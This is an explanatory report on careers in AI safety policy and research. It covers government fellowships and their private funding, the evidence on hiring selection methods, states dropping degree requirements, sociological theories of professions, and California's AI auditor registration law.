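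The PMF Program, the last in the table, recruited people with advanced degrees, according to its 2020 *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, and was for decades a main route into federal management. President Trump ordered its termination in February 2025, and it no longer takes fellows. The loss of this publicly funded route gives privately funded fellowships more influence over who enters government.

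In its call for applications, Horizon puts attitude, abilities and knowledge ahead of formal credentials. It accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise, alongside work experience, research and policy writing. No programme covered here comes closer to how AI safety non-profits hire.

TechCongress's rules are harder to interpret. It tells applicants that they do not necessarily need formal technical training and that a bootcamp graduate would be well qualified. However, early-career applicants need two to six years of experience "after an undergraduate degree", and TechCongress asks for the month and year they graduated in its eligibility calculator, which a self-taught programmer without a degree could not provide. TechCongress may well make exceptions, but applicants would have to ask.

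### Citizenship and clearance

Horizon cannot sponsor visas, but it does not require citizenship. *Horizon Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2025) reported that green-card holders could apply for the 2026 round. For the 2025 round, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on LessWrong, also invited foreign students on OPT, which lets graduates of American universities work for a limited time. TechCongress accepts only US citizens and people covered by DACA, a programme for people who came to the country as children. The American Political Science Association's congressional fellowship is open to non-citizens who already have the right immigration status, according to its *Prospective Fellow Resources*.

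A private salary therefore helps some foreign researchers work in offices that could not easily employ them. The advantage may be temporary, since a green-card holder could spend a year at the Commerce Department and still be ineligible for a job at the center, which employs only citizens. Horizon also warns non-citizens that they may miss out on placements that require a security clearance. TechCongress fellows do not need a clearance, but committees that handle classified information may hesitate to host someone without one.

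### Europe

Talos, a Brussels-based programme, trains people for careers in European AI policy. It has combined online teaching, a period in Brussels and, for some fellows, placements of several months, mainly at think tanks. Fellows can get to know Commission officials and learn how EU law works, but to join the AI Office after a think-tank placement, they would still have to meet all its conditions for contract agents.

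The Commission's nearest equivalent to an American fellow on loan is the seconded national expert. A national administration normally keeps paying the expert, who works in Brussels for a few years and then goes home. This keeps private money out of the office, but a researcher trained in the AI safety community would first need a job in a national government. For such researchers, Talos is mostly a way to build knowledge and contacts before entering a competition or answering a contract call.

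### Who gets selected

Fellowships could drop their degree requirements and still choose people from the same few universities. Horizon and TechCongress, both American non-profits, try to avoid this. Horizon grades application materials without names and pays candidates for the work test, so people who cannot afford unpaid work can still take it. TechCongress reads anonymous résumés first and pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful candidate from an under-represented community.

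TechCongress tells applicants to remove their names, photographs and LinkedIn addresses but does not mention universities, so a reviewer can presumably still see a Stanford degree. Later rounds are not anonymous because they depend on interviews and references. Fellows must then persuade an office to host them, and the office doesn't have to publish criteria or explain a refusal. Nearly all find a host, so this stage probably affects where fellows work more than whether they get a placement.

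Published information about fellows' backgrounds is too limited to establish what credentials they hold. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 fellows of 2026 with their offices and subjects but not their education. Nine of them work on AI, among other subjects. Horizon's call for applications describes its past fellows by profession, including engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors, and most people in those jobs have degrees. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the junior fellows were mostly recent college graduates.

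Even a fair process would select few people without degrees. They made up 2% to 3% of the MATS groups, and at that rate a Horizon class of 35 would include about one. A single class without any would not prove that the programme excludes them, but if several hundred fellows across the programmes included none, the flexible wording would look much less meaningful. Horizon and TechCongress could show whether they select people without degrees by publishing the education levels of their applicants and fellows, which they could do without identifying anyone.

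### Objections to private funding

Criticism of Horizon began with its funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, started the fellowship as a project and gave it almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Open Philanthropy had also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Horizon later became a separate non-profit and looked for other donors. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million (39%) from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

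Horizon also funds other programmes. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. Choosing a different fellowship therefore does not completely separate an applicant or host from Horizon's donors.

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised for Fortune a Politico investigation published that October, when the Senate was considering how to regulate AI. It found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards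 speculative long-term risks and away from rules that would immediately constrain technology companies.

Two years later, in autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made nearly the opposite complaint, linking Horizon to limits on chip exports to China, which chip companies dislike. It associated this policy with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and counts AI risk among its priorities. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department's export bureau. Both then received offers to continue in government. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips.

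None of this shows that a fellow wrote a policy for a donor. Banks's office did not say whether its fellow had worked on the bill, and many politicians in both parties favoured export controls for national security reasons. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised an objection that applies even if no fellow took instructions from a donor. He called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

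Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology and lets their hosts direct their work. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that some critics of AI companies used to work for them. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. The Washington Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

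These replies are a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows orders, but a weaker one to the concern that donors gain influence by choosing which subjects to fund. An understaffed office will take free help, and that help comes in the fields donors care about. An adviser on AI risk may then get time with a senator that an adviser on rural hospitals does not, even if the donor never speaks to the AI adviser.

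The controversy has also become a practical risk for fellows. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a White House memo attacking the movement. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, has linked effective altruism to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher AI rules. The reported attacks are on effective altruism, not fellowships, but a federal agency can refuse to host a fellow, and a manager may not want to defend one whose salary comes partly from Moskovitz.

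### Ethics rules and a public alternative

Fellows in Congress must follow most of the rules that apply to staff. House and Senate rules restrict gifts and outside payments for speeches and articles, and some fellows may have to disclose their finances. Senate Rule 41 requires anyone who works there full-time for more than 90 days but is not a government employee to agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. TechCongress also requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest, including through a partner or dependant. In federal agencies, a criminal law bars people on loan from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's.

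Most of these rules concern financial gain. If a donor wants export controls out of fear of AI and would not profit from them, a fellow can probably work on export controls all year without breaking these rules. Banning fellows from every subject that interests a donor would go too far, since Horizon's donors are interested in AI and its fellows are there because they know about AI. Disclosure is more practical. TechCongress already publishes each fellow's office and subjects. Also publishing the main donors and the bills each fellow worked on would let outsiders look for links between donors and fellows' work.

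Congress could also pay for the expertise itself. From 1972 until the mid-1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports under a board split equally between the two parties. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who supports fellowships but asks why the legislature relies on outsiders to supply people it could hire. Replacing the office might cost about $100 million a year, according to one estimate, while 35 Horizon fellows on the standard salary and benefits would cost about $5.1 million. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs the expertise permanently and that fellowships are too small to supply it.

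Until that happens, the realistic alternative to a fellow's advice is often a company's. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer. A foundation-funded fellow at least answers to the office every day, and the office can ignore the fellow's advice or end the placement.

### Applicants A, B and C as fellows

Suppose that all three are US citizens and want to work on AI policy.

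Applicant A, who has no degree, could apply to Horizon as a full fellow, since A's four years of paid safety work exceed the usual three. The fellowship would pay $130,000 and might place A in an agency that could not employ A as a computer scientist. A's best chance of staying in government afterward is probably in Congress, where an office could hire A directly. AAAS would reject A, and TechCongress would have to decide how to count A's experience, since it did not follow a degree. A could also start with Horizon's part-time online accelerator. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) set no minimum for education or experience.

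Applicant B, who has a computer science degree and three years of research since a safety fellowship, fits Horizon's standard level and TechCongress's early-career level. Horizon pays $52,000 a year more. Both programmes would count B's safety research as expertise, but B would have to explain it to people who have never read an alignment paper, and both test that skill.

Applicant C's PhD qualifies them for all three American programmes, including AAAS. Horizon would place C at the same level and salary as A. TechCongress counts years of graduate study as experience, so C's pay there depends on how long C studied. With a one-year master's, a four-year PhD and one year of work, C has six years of experience and would get the early-career rate of $78,000. If the PhD had taken six years, C would have eight years and could be a senior fellow on $100,600.

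## What happened when governments dropped degree requirements

Horizon can take fellows without degrees because it tests them in other ways, including a paid work test. A public employer that drops its degree requirement also needs another way to choose among applicants, and psychologists have long studied which selection methods work.

US federal agencies let technical experts judge applicants for computing posts, which helped managers find people they wanted to hire. Separately, 25 states set out to remove degree requirements from many state jobs. Their policies changed job adverts, but there is little evidence so far that they changed who got the jobs.

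### How well selection methods predict performance

Psychologists rate a selection method by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's results on it and how well they do the job. A coefficient of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 would mean the method predicts performance perfectly.

Across 59 studies, tests of the knowledge needed for a particular job had an average correlation of .31 with job performance. This underestimates the relationship, because performance is usually measured by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors often rate the same person differently. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the reliability of such ratings at .60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for this by dividing .31 by the square root of .60 gives .40.

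Suppose 100 people apply for 10 posts, and the employer hires the 10 with the highest test scores. If scores follow a bell curve, those 10 average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by the test's validity of .40 gives an expected job performance .70 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 76% of applicants. Choosing by years of experience, which has a validity of .07, would lower that to 55%, and choosing at random would lower it to 50%.

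The table compares the revised estimates with Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates, which employers and researchers cited for more than 20 years. The last column gives the value each method should exceed in 90% of settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job-knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
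| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Reasoning test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |
| Years of education | .10 | Not re-estimated | Unknown |

Some estimates fell because of newer data, and others because Sackett and colleagues rejected an old correction. Employers can rate only the people they hire. If they hired on a test, those people's scores bunch together near the top, and the correlation between their scores and ratings understates how well the test would predict performance among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When an employer hires the top half on a test, the adjustment raises it by 67%.

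But about 80% of the studies gave the test to existing employees, who had been hired in some other way. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so the adjustment should usually be below 10%. Earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to both kinds of study.

Critics replied that existing employees can also be an unusually narrow group, for instance if their employer hired them with a similar test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, agreed that this can happen but thought it rare, because the two methods would have to correlate above .70 and the employer would have to hire no more than one applicant in ten. Even with more generous corrections, their 2022 estimate for reasoning tests rose only to .36. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates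 and General Mental Ability Validity*, also found overcorrection but attributed it to the use of national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants.

Researchers also disagree about how to express validity. Squaring an observed correlation of .20 gives 4%, the share of variation in ratings that the method accounts for. Foster and colleagues proposed counting only the variation that reflects real differences between workers, which would raise the figure to 16%. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* defends the ordinary correlation. Both sides think selection tests work better than one would guess from their small coefficients.

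These disputes matter most for reasoning tests. Structured interviews and job-specific tests rank near the top in both the old and new estimates, and public bodies can use them without breaking the merit principle. However, the validity of structured interviews ranges from .18 to .66 across the middle 80% of settings, depending partly on how carefully the employer designs them.

A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century found that the validity of reasoning tests was lower still, at .23. Sackett and colleagues found that removing the reasoning test from a six-part selection process reduced overall validity only from .61 to .56. The reasoning test also produces the largest gap in average scores between Black and white Americans, about .79 standard deviations, compared with .23 for structured interviews. These findings weaken the case for the reasoning tests that the EU sets for all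 its candidates, though such tests remain cheap to give to very large numbers of applicants, unlike interviews.

There is less evidence about education. Sackett and colleagues did not revise the old estimate because the 1984 study behind it reported too little information to check. That estimate also concerns years of schooling across ordinary occupations, so it is weak evidence about whether a doctorate in machine learning prepares someone for safety research. The first year in a job could matter a lot and the seventh very little, so the .07 for experience doesn't prove that a minimum is useless. It does count against the EU's practice of demanding seven years from one candidate and five from another.

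### Experts instead of self-ratings

In ordinary federal hiring, applicants often rated their own skills on a questionnaire, and personnel officials without technical training checked their résumés. Applicants who rated themselves as experts could reach the hiring manager's list ahead of more capable people who rated themselves more modestly. Managers often rejected everyone on the list.

In January 2019 the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists in the federal government, joined OPM to test an alternative at the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of the Interior. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019), the process had five main steps:

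1. Specialists in the field met personnel officials and agreed what a new employee must be able to do from the first day.
2. The agency published a short advert, which closed at midnight on the day it reached 100 applicants.
3. Specialists read the work history in each résumé, up to two pages at Health and three at Interior.
4. Those who passed had a structured telephone interview with one specialist and, if they passed that, a second interview that tested the skills at a different level.
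5. Personnel officials checked that the specialists had documented their reasons, applied veterans' preference and sent the list to the hiring managers.

Nobody counted as qualified until after the interviews. The table compares each pilot with earlier hiring at the same department.

| Department and method | Applicants found qualified | Number qualified | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, usual method | 51% | 124 | 3 |
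| Health, experts | 22% | 36 | 7 |
| Interior, usual method | 95% | 73 | 0 |
| Interior, experts | 11% | 25 | 13 |

The managers at Interior had wanted seven people. They chose nobody from one list, then more than half of the people on a later list a third as long. Managers in the two pilots made their first choices 11 to 16 days after receiving the lists, compared with a government average of 37 days to make a selection.

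These results are encouraging, but the design was weak. The team that ran the pilots also evaluated them, and no agency assigned applicants to the two methods at random. Interior's "usual method" was a single earlier competition. The team counted selections, so the results don't show whether the new employees performed better. Managers may have made those selections simply because they trusted a list their own colleagues had drawn up.

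The pilots also did not change degree rules. Interior's posts were in series 2210, the IT series that is open to people without degrees. The pilots changed who judged applicants' experience. Under this process, Applicant A, who has no degree, could explain four years of safety work to a specialist instead of relying on a personnel official to recognise it.

Across 17 completed hiring actions since 2019, the U.S. Digital Service counted 6,450 applicants, 933 qualified people, 406 selections and 274 accepted offers. About a third of the selections did not lead to an accepted offer. The Chance to Compete Act has since pushed agencies towards direct assessment.

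The method takes a lot of experts' time. More than 100 to 200 applications overwhelmed a group of eight to ten specialists, so both adverts closed after just two days. This favoured people who heard about the jobs first, and community-trained researchers outside government would be unlikely to hear in time. The team required each pilot to have at least five specialists and five vacancies, and calculated that the cost per hire matched the industry average only once an agency made six selections.

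Agencies with fewer vacancies can share a list of qualified applicants. In the *CX hiring pilot*, several agencies jointly assessed applicants for jobs improving the public's experience of government services. Of the 44 people who qualified, agencies selected 22, and 17 accepted.

### The states that followed Maryland

Maryland's governor, Larry Hogan, removed bachelor's degree requirements from thousands of state jobs in March 2022. Colorado followed in April. Two weeks later, Tennessee's legislature barred state agencies from requiring a bachelor's degree unless studying for one was the only reasonable way to gain the necessary skills. An agency hiring an AI researcher could probably argue that the exception applied.

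By October 2024, 25 states had adopted similar measures. These states were short of applicants. Applications per public-sector job fell by 74% between 2016 and 2022, and half of the jobs attracted ten applicants or fewer.

The best evidence on who got the jobs comes from Colorado. According to ABC 17 News, people without degrees made up 25% of those hired in 2024 into the job categories that now emphasise skills (1,588 of roughly 6,350). The share was about the same in 2023, but Colorado began counting these hires only that year, a year after the governor's order, so the figures can't show whether the share jumped at the start or never moved. Similar data from other states are scarce, and no controlled study of state hiring before and after the change appears to exist.

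The National Governors Association's *Empowering Progress* (2025) reports lower vacancy rates, more applications and better job fit in Maryland, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts. These benefits matter to an understaffed agency, but they could come entirely from additional applicants with degrees.

Fewer job adverts now require a degree in some US states. In Maryland, the share without a degree requirement rose from 32% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, according to Lightcast (2025), which collects job adverts. In Tennessee, it rose from 27% in 2019 to 39% in 2024, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's *Government That Delivers*. Pennsylvania removed the requirement from 92% of its state government positions, about 65,000 jobs.

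Some of that change might have happened without any policy. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tried to isolate the effect of policy using a decade of job adverts. Allowing for the state, the occupation and general trends over time, it estimated that each additional year of a state's policy lowered the probability that an advert required a bachelor's degree by 2.5 percentage points. Over two years that is 5 points, a third of the rise in Maryland. Three of the four researchers work for Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for workers without degrees, so they had some reason to hope for a larger effect.

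The same study suggests that changing written rules may not be enough. Connecticut removed preferences for degrees in the 1980s, yet in 2024, after spending a year studying its own hiring, it passed another law to remove degree requirements. Cooper supports these policies in *How states can fight unreasonable college degree requirements* but concedes that nobody can yet conclude that they have increased hiring of people without degrees.

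### What companies did after changing their adverts

*Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, measured hires directly. It examined about 11,300 roles at large employers, counting each occupation at each employer as one role. Each employer had dropped the role's degree requirement in 2014 or later and had hired enough people into the role for at least a year before and after. The researchers identified these hires from a database of 65 million American workers' online career histories.

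In roles that dropped the degree requirement, the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Only 3.6% of roles had dropped it, so an estimated 97,000 extra people without degrees got jobs in 2023, fewer than 1 in 700 of that year's 77 million hires.

That is far less than employers' own accounts suggest. NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of hiring managers said their company had dropped the bachelor's requirement for some roles within the past year.

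Employers differed widely around this average. About 37% made a lasting change and hired about 18% more people without degrees into the affected roles. Another 45% changed their job adverts but not their hiring. The remaining 18% improved at first but then went back to their old habits.

Government bodies were well represented among the employers that made a lasting change, which included Minnesota and Denver. Massachusetts was among those that reverted, although the governors' report praises it. The two assessments may cover different periods, since the Harvard and Burning Glass data go back to 2014.

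Sigelman and colleagues attribute the weak results to how managers choose between candidates after a job is advertised. Managers may still treat a degree as a sign of ability or a safer choice. Assessing skills also takes longer than checking a CV for a degree, and leaving a job vacant is expensive. This explanation fits the federal pilots, where managers selected more people when someone else had already assessed the candidates' skills.

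### What applies to AI safety posts

The state policies and the company study concern bachelor's degree requirements, which matter little in AI safety because nearly all MATS applicants have been to college. Many of them have no master's degree, so the AI Office's decision to stop requiring one could affect many more people in this field than Maryland's policy would. But nobody appears to have published a study of who gets hired after an employer drops a master's or PhD requirement.

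The states also had too few applicants, whereas a well-known AI safety employer may have far too many. An agency with eight applicants gains a lot if two more become eligible. An employer with 300 can drop its degree requirement and still fill its shortlist with PhDs, because a tired assessor has to reject most applicants quickly.

Using experts to judge applicants should suit AI safety well, since personnel officials can hardly assess an interpretability experiment, but finding enough experts is difficult. The upper limit in the federal pilots was 20 applications per specialist. At that rate, MATS would have needed 110 specialists to review the 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026. Rocket and colleagues' estimate of the number of technical AI safety researchers in the winter of 2023–24 was less than five times that. MATS used a language model for the first screening, which the U.S. Digital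 Service advised against in 2019 after Amazon and Google told it that they had abandoned such systems because of bias.

Small numbers of hires also make it hard for an employer to check whether its tests predict job performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .31, an employer needs about 80 people who took the same test, were hired and were then rated. Neither AISI nor the American center is likely to have that many people in similar jobs. Several institutes could pool their results if they agreed on some shared tasks and a single way of rating staff, but they would have to share sensitive personnel data, and a correlation found at one institute might not hold at another.

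The estimate of .33 for work samples comes from studies that predate current AI tools, in which people did the work themselves. A candidate can now get a language model to write much of a take-home coding test or policy memo, and an assessor may be unable to tell. The test could then measure access to a good model, or willingness to break the rules. Requiring a degree doesn't avoid this problem, because students can use the same tools for their coursework.

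An employer can respond by watching the candidate work, or by asking in an interview why they chose a method and what they would do if a result failed to replicate. This favours the structured interview, which is already the best predictor in the table, but it takes up more of the scarce experts' time. The employer could also allow the tools, since researchers use them at work, and set a harder task, such as finding the flaw in an evaluation that a model has written. Sackett and colleagues' estimates don't cover such tests, so an institute that adopted one would not know its validity until it had hired and rated enough people.

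## Is AI safety becoming a profession? What sociology says

An AI institute's hiring test determines only whom that institute hires. The people it rejects can do the same work for a company, a university or another government. Someone who fails the examinations for doctors or lawyers, however, usually cannot practise at all. Sociologists have studied how an occupation gains control over who may do its work, and who benefits from that control.

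The National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of a 2013 report on cybersecurity workers, describes several ways to control entry to an occupation. An employer can require a degree or certificate for its own jobs. An accredited body can certify people who pass an exam, and they must renew the certification and can lose it for misconduct. A government can forbid anyone to practise without a licence.

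Almost all credential requirements in AI safety are hiring rules, so a self-taught hacker whom the American center could not employ as a computer scientist can still apply to AISI. Security vetting applies across employers, because none can give uncleared staff regular access to secret material, but much safety research involves no state secrets.

### Wilensky's steps

The sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of 18 occupations and found a typical path. People start doing the work full-time. Somebody opens a training school, and universities later offer the training. Practitioners form an association, campaign for a licence and adopt a formal code of ethics. Wilensky attributed departures from this path to struggles for power and status. The table applies this path to AI safety.

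| Step | Evidence in AI safety | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | About 500 technical researchers in winter 2023–24 | Yes |
| Training school | About 2,200 applicants for some 120 MATS places in summer 2026 | Yes |
| University programme | A lectureship in AI safety at York in 2026, but few degrees in the subject | Partly |
| Association | First conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in February 2025 | Partly |
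| Licence | California's register of AI auditors, compulsory from January 2029 | Only for one task in one state |
| Code of ethics | None that binds safety researchers as a group | No |

Universities are in an unusual position because machine learning already had its own PhD when the first safety fellowships opened, and most fellows attend these training schools in addition to getting a university education. If universities begin to award many degrees in AI safety, employers will be able to ask for one, and some of the people who built the field will not have it.

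Professional associations and codes of ethics are weak in AI safety because researchers don't need them to get or keep a job. AISI doesn't ask applicants to belong to an AI safety association. Safety researchers can join computing societies and follow their codes of ethics, but a researcher who broke a code could lose the membership and still keep the job.

Wilensky thought very few occupations would ever gain the authority of medicine or law. In a passage reprinted in Hypercritical Writing's *Notes on Professionalism* (2014), he listed architecture and dentistry as professions by the early 1900s and social work as still becoming one. He doubted that advertising, public relations and funeral directing would become professions, because they were too market-oriented. AI safety could have a similar problem, since companies that sell AI models employ many of the people who judge whether those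 models are safe.

An occupation's claim to exclusive control also depends on the kind of knowledge it uses. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a later comment on his article, Wilensky (1980) called this his most original theme. The claim is weak if the knowledge is so general that laypeople share it, or so narrow that somebody can easily program it. It is strongest if the knowledge mixes book learning with judgement that people acquire by working under supervision.

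By that standard, people who design AI safety evaluations have a better claim to be a profession than policy generalists or people who run standard tests. Designing a test that distinguishes a deceptive model from a mistaken one takes the supervised practice that Wilensky had in mind, whereas an educated reader can follow the main arguments about why advanced AI might be dangerous, and a script can run a published benchmark.

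An established profession also governs itself. Trappenburg and Noordegraaf's *Fighting the Enemy Within?* traces an argument from Wilensky that only doctors can judge other doctors' competence, and that the public lets them do so because it believes they put patients first. Government safety researchers have little of this autonomy, because ministers and personnel rules limit what they work on and whom they can hire.

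Wilensky's data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers suggested that bureaucracy weakens the ideal of service more than it weakens autonomy. The American center may be an example. Its researchers might still choose their own methods, but the center has stopped publishing, so they can't easily warn the public about what they find. Wilensky expected future occupations to mix professional and bureaucratic features, as AISI's researchers do. They are civil servants, but they are hired partly for their published research.

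### Abbott's rivals

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) compares professions in England, France and America over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Abbott argues for studying them as one system rather than one at a time. Each profession tries to control a kind of work, which he calls its jurisdiction, and one profession often gains work that another loses.

A group can claim control of a type of work in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. It may win complete control, divide the work with a rival, supervise the rival or settle for giving advice. Abstract knowledge helps, because a group with a general theory can redefine a new problem as one it already knows how to solve.

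AI safety is a new problem of this kind, and at least five occupations have a ready definition of it.

| Occupation | How it tends to define the problem | Evidence of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A model has the wrong goals or hidden abilities | Research posts at AISI and Oxford, 2026 |
| Security | An attacker can exploit the system | AISI's change from "Safety" to "Security", February 2025 |
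| Law | A company has broken a legal duty | An AI Office post leading work on technical requirements, open only to people with a master's in law, 2025 |
| Safety engineering | Nobody has made a sound argument that the system is safe enough | York's lectureship, which required knowledge of safety analysis, 2026 |
| Accountancy and audit | A company's controls are missing or do not work | Special treatment in California's auditor law, 2026 |

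Hiring rules can decide which profession gets the work before anyone compares results, as the AI Office's law-degree requirement did. The EU also requires contract agents to work under officials or temporary agents, which is close to what Abbott meant by the subordination of one group to another.

Machine-learning researchers have the strongest claim to understand why a model behaves as it does. Auditors and lawyers have licences, disciplinary bodies and long experience of dealing with legislators. Safety researchers could plausibly end up doing the testing while another profession signs the report. They would then have little control over their work, and their credentials would matter less than the signatory's.

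### Closure and who gains from it

Closure theorists are more suspicious of credentials. Social closure means that a group reserves opportunities for people who meet its entry conditions. The idea comes from Max Weber, and three sociologists applied it to modern credentials in the late 1970s.

Frank Parkin saw property and credentials as two of the main ways a privileged class excludes others. He contrasted exclusion with usurpation, in which the excluded try to win a share for themselves. Randall Collins argued that people learn most job skills at work, and that employers demand ever more schooling largely because status groups compete for good positions. Magali Sarfatti Larson described a collective project in which an occupation turns scarce knowledge into income and status. The encyclopedia entry *Professionals and Professionalization* summarises her view that professional associations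 try to control the market for their members' services, especially by limiting competition from people without certificates.

Kim Weeden made the theory testable in 2002 by examining 488 American occupations and five kinds of barrier: licences, educational credentials, voluntary certification, associations and unions. A barrier can raise pay by limiting the number of workers, but also by increasing demand for the service, steering customers to members or signalling quality. High pay in a protected occupation therefore doesn't prove that its members gained by keeping rivals out.

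Later research disagrees on the size of the effect, and on whether licences have one. Bol and Weeden (2013), in *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom*, found that closure raised average occupational pay in both countries, with strong effects from vocational credentials and unions. One American estimate puts the premium for a compulsory licence at about 7.5% of hourly pay. But Work in Progress' *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages* (2017) reports no effect on pay, and an average increase of more than 7% in the number of workers after an occupation became licensed. It attributes the increase to licences giving newcomers a published set of steps to follow. These findings may not apply to a field of a few hundred specialists, because they concern much larger occupations such as nursing. The Cato Institute puts the share of employed Americans with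 a licence at 21.7% in 2022.

In AI safety, the employers with the strictest credential requirements often pay the least. Oxford, for example, pays less than Anthropic. This is consistent with closure theory, which predicts higher pay when a barrier limits the supply of workers to a whole occupation. A university's rule limits competition only for its own posts, and companies can still hire anybody. People hired under these rules gain access and security more than money.

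| Barrier | Who gains | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| PhD for faculty posts | People with doctorates, and the universities that train them | Less competition for permanent posts |
| UK residence for clearance | Long-term residents and people already cleared | An earlier start, and preference for some posts |
| US citizenship at the American center | American researchers | No foreign competition for staff jobs |
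| References for fellowships | People who know someone in the field | Better odds of admission |

The state imposes the residence and citizenship barriers for security reasons, and no association of researchers campaigned for them, but they still exclude people. Closure theory is more useful for identifying who benefits from a rule than for explaining why it was written.

Community-trained researchers control who gets into the fellowships. In Parkin's terms, they were usurpers when they asked governments to recognise their training, and they had some success when AISI listed MATS as useful experience in June 2026. If AISI made a fellowship compulsory, they would become an excluding group. MATS had about 18 applicants for each place that summer, so the requirement would keep out far more people than a bachelor's degree does.

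### California's register of AI auditors

California has come closer to a rule for a whole occupation than any employer covered here. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the same day, one on how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law and the other, AB 1405, on auditors. Under the auditor law, enacted on 9 September 2026 and reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency.

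A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. The audit law therefore probably doesn't apply to an academic who tests a model for a paper, or to a company's own safety researcher. But an independent evaluator hired to check a company's legal compliance would normally have to register.

The entry conditions are mostly paperwork. Applicants pay a fee, which cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and give the agency:

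- a business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which they conduct audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations they hold
- a description of their services in no more than 500 words
- a written procedure that names the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate

The law does not require auditors to have a degree, pass an examination, have a set number of years of experience or hold a particular citizenship. They must disclose any certifications they have, but they don't need any. Applicant A, who has no degree, could register on the same terms as Applicant C, who has a PhD.

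The rules on conduct are much stricter. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or accept an audit if a financial or business interest would impair their independence. Each report must describe the audit's limits, including any gaps in the auditor's access, and auditors must keep the evidence for ten years. They may not retaliate against employees who report violations. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after notifying the auditor and allowing a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

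AB 1405 therefore has the legal force of a licence but requires no test of competence. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Entry could still become harder, because the agency may adopt further standards of competence. An auditing firm must already ensure that each team collectively has the necessary skills. Clients may also start to rank auditors by their published certifications, which would make certification compulsory in practice for anyone who wants work.

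Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants therefore answer largely to their own board, while a former safety researcher who audits AI models answers to the agency. Abbott's theory would predict this kind of legal advantage for an old profession entering a new market.

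The law's limits on auditors working for their clients also became weaker. In 2025 the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes as an enrolment scheme with minimum standards, would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text stops an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and then immediately negotiate a job there.

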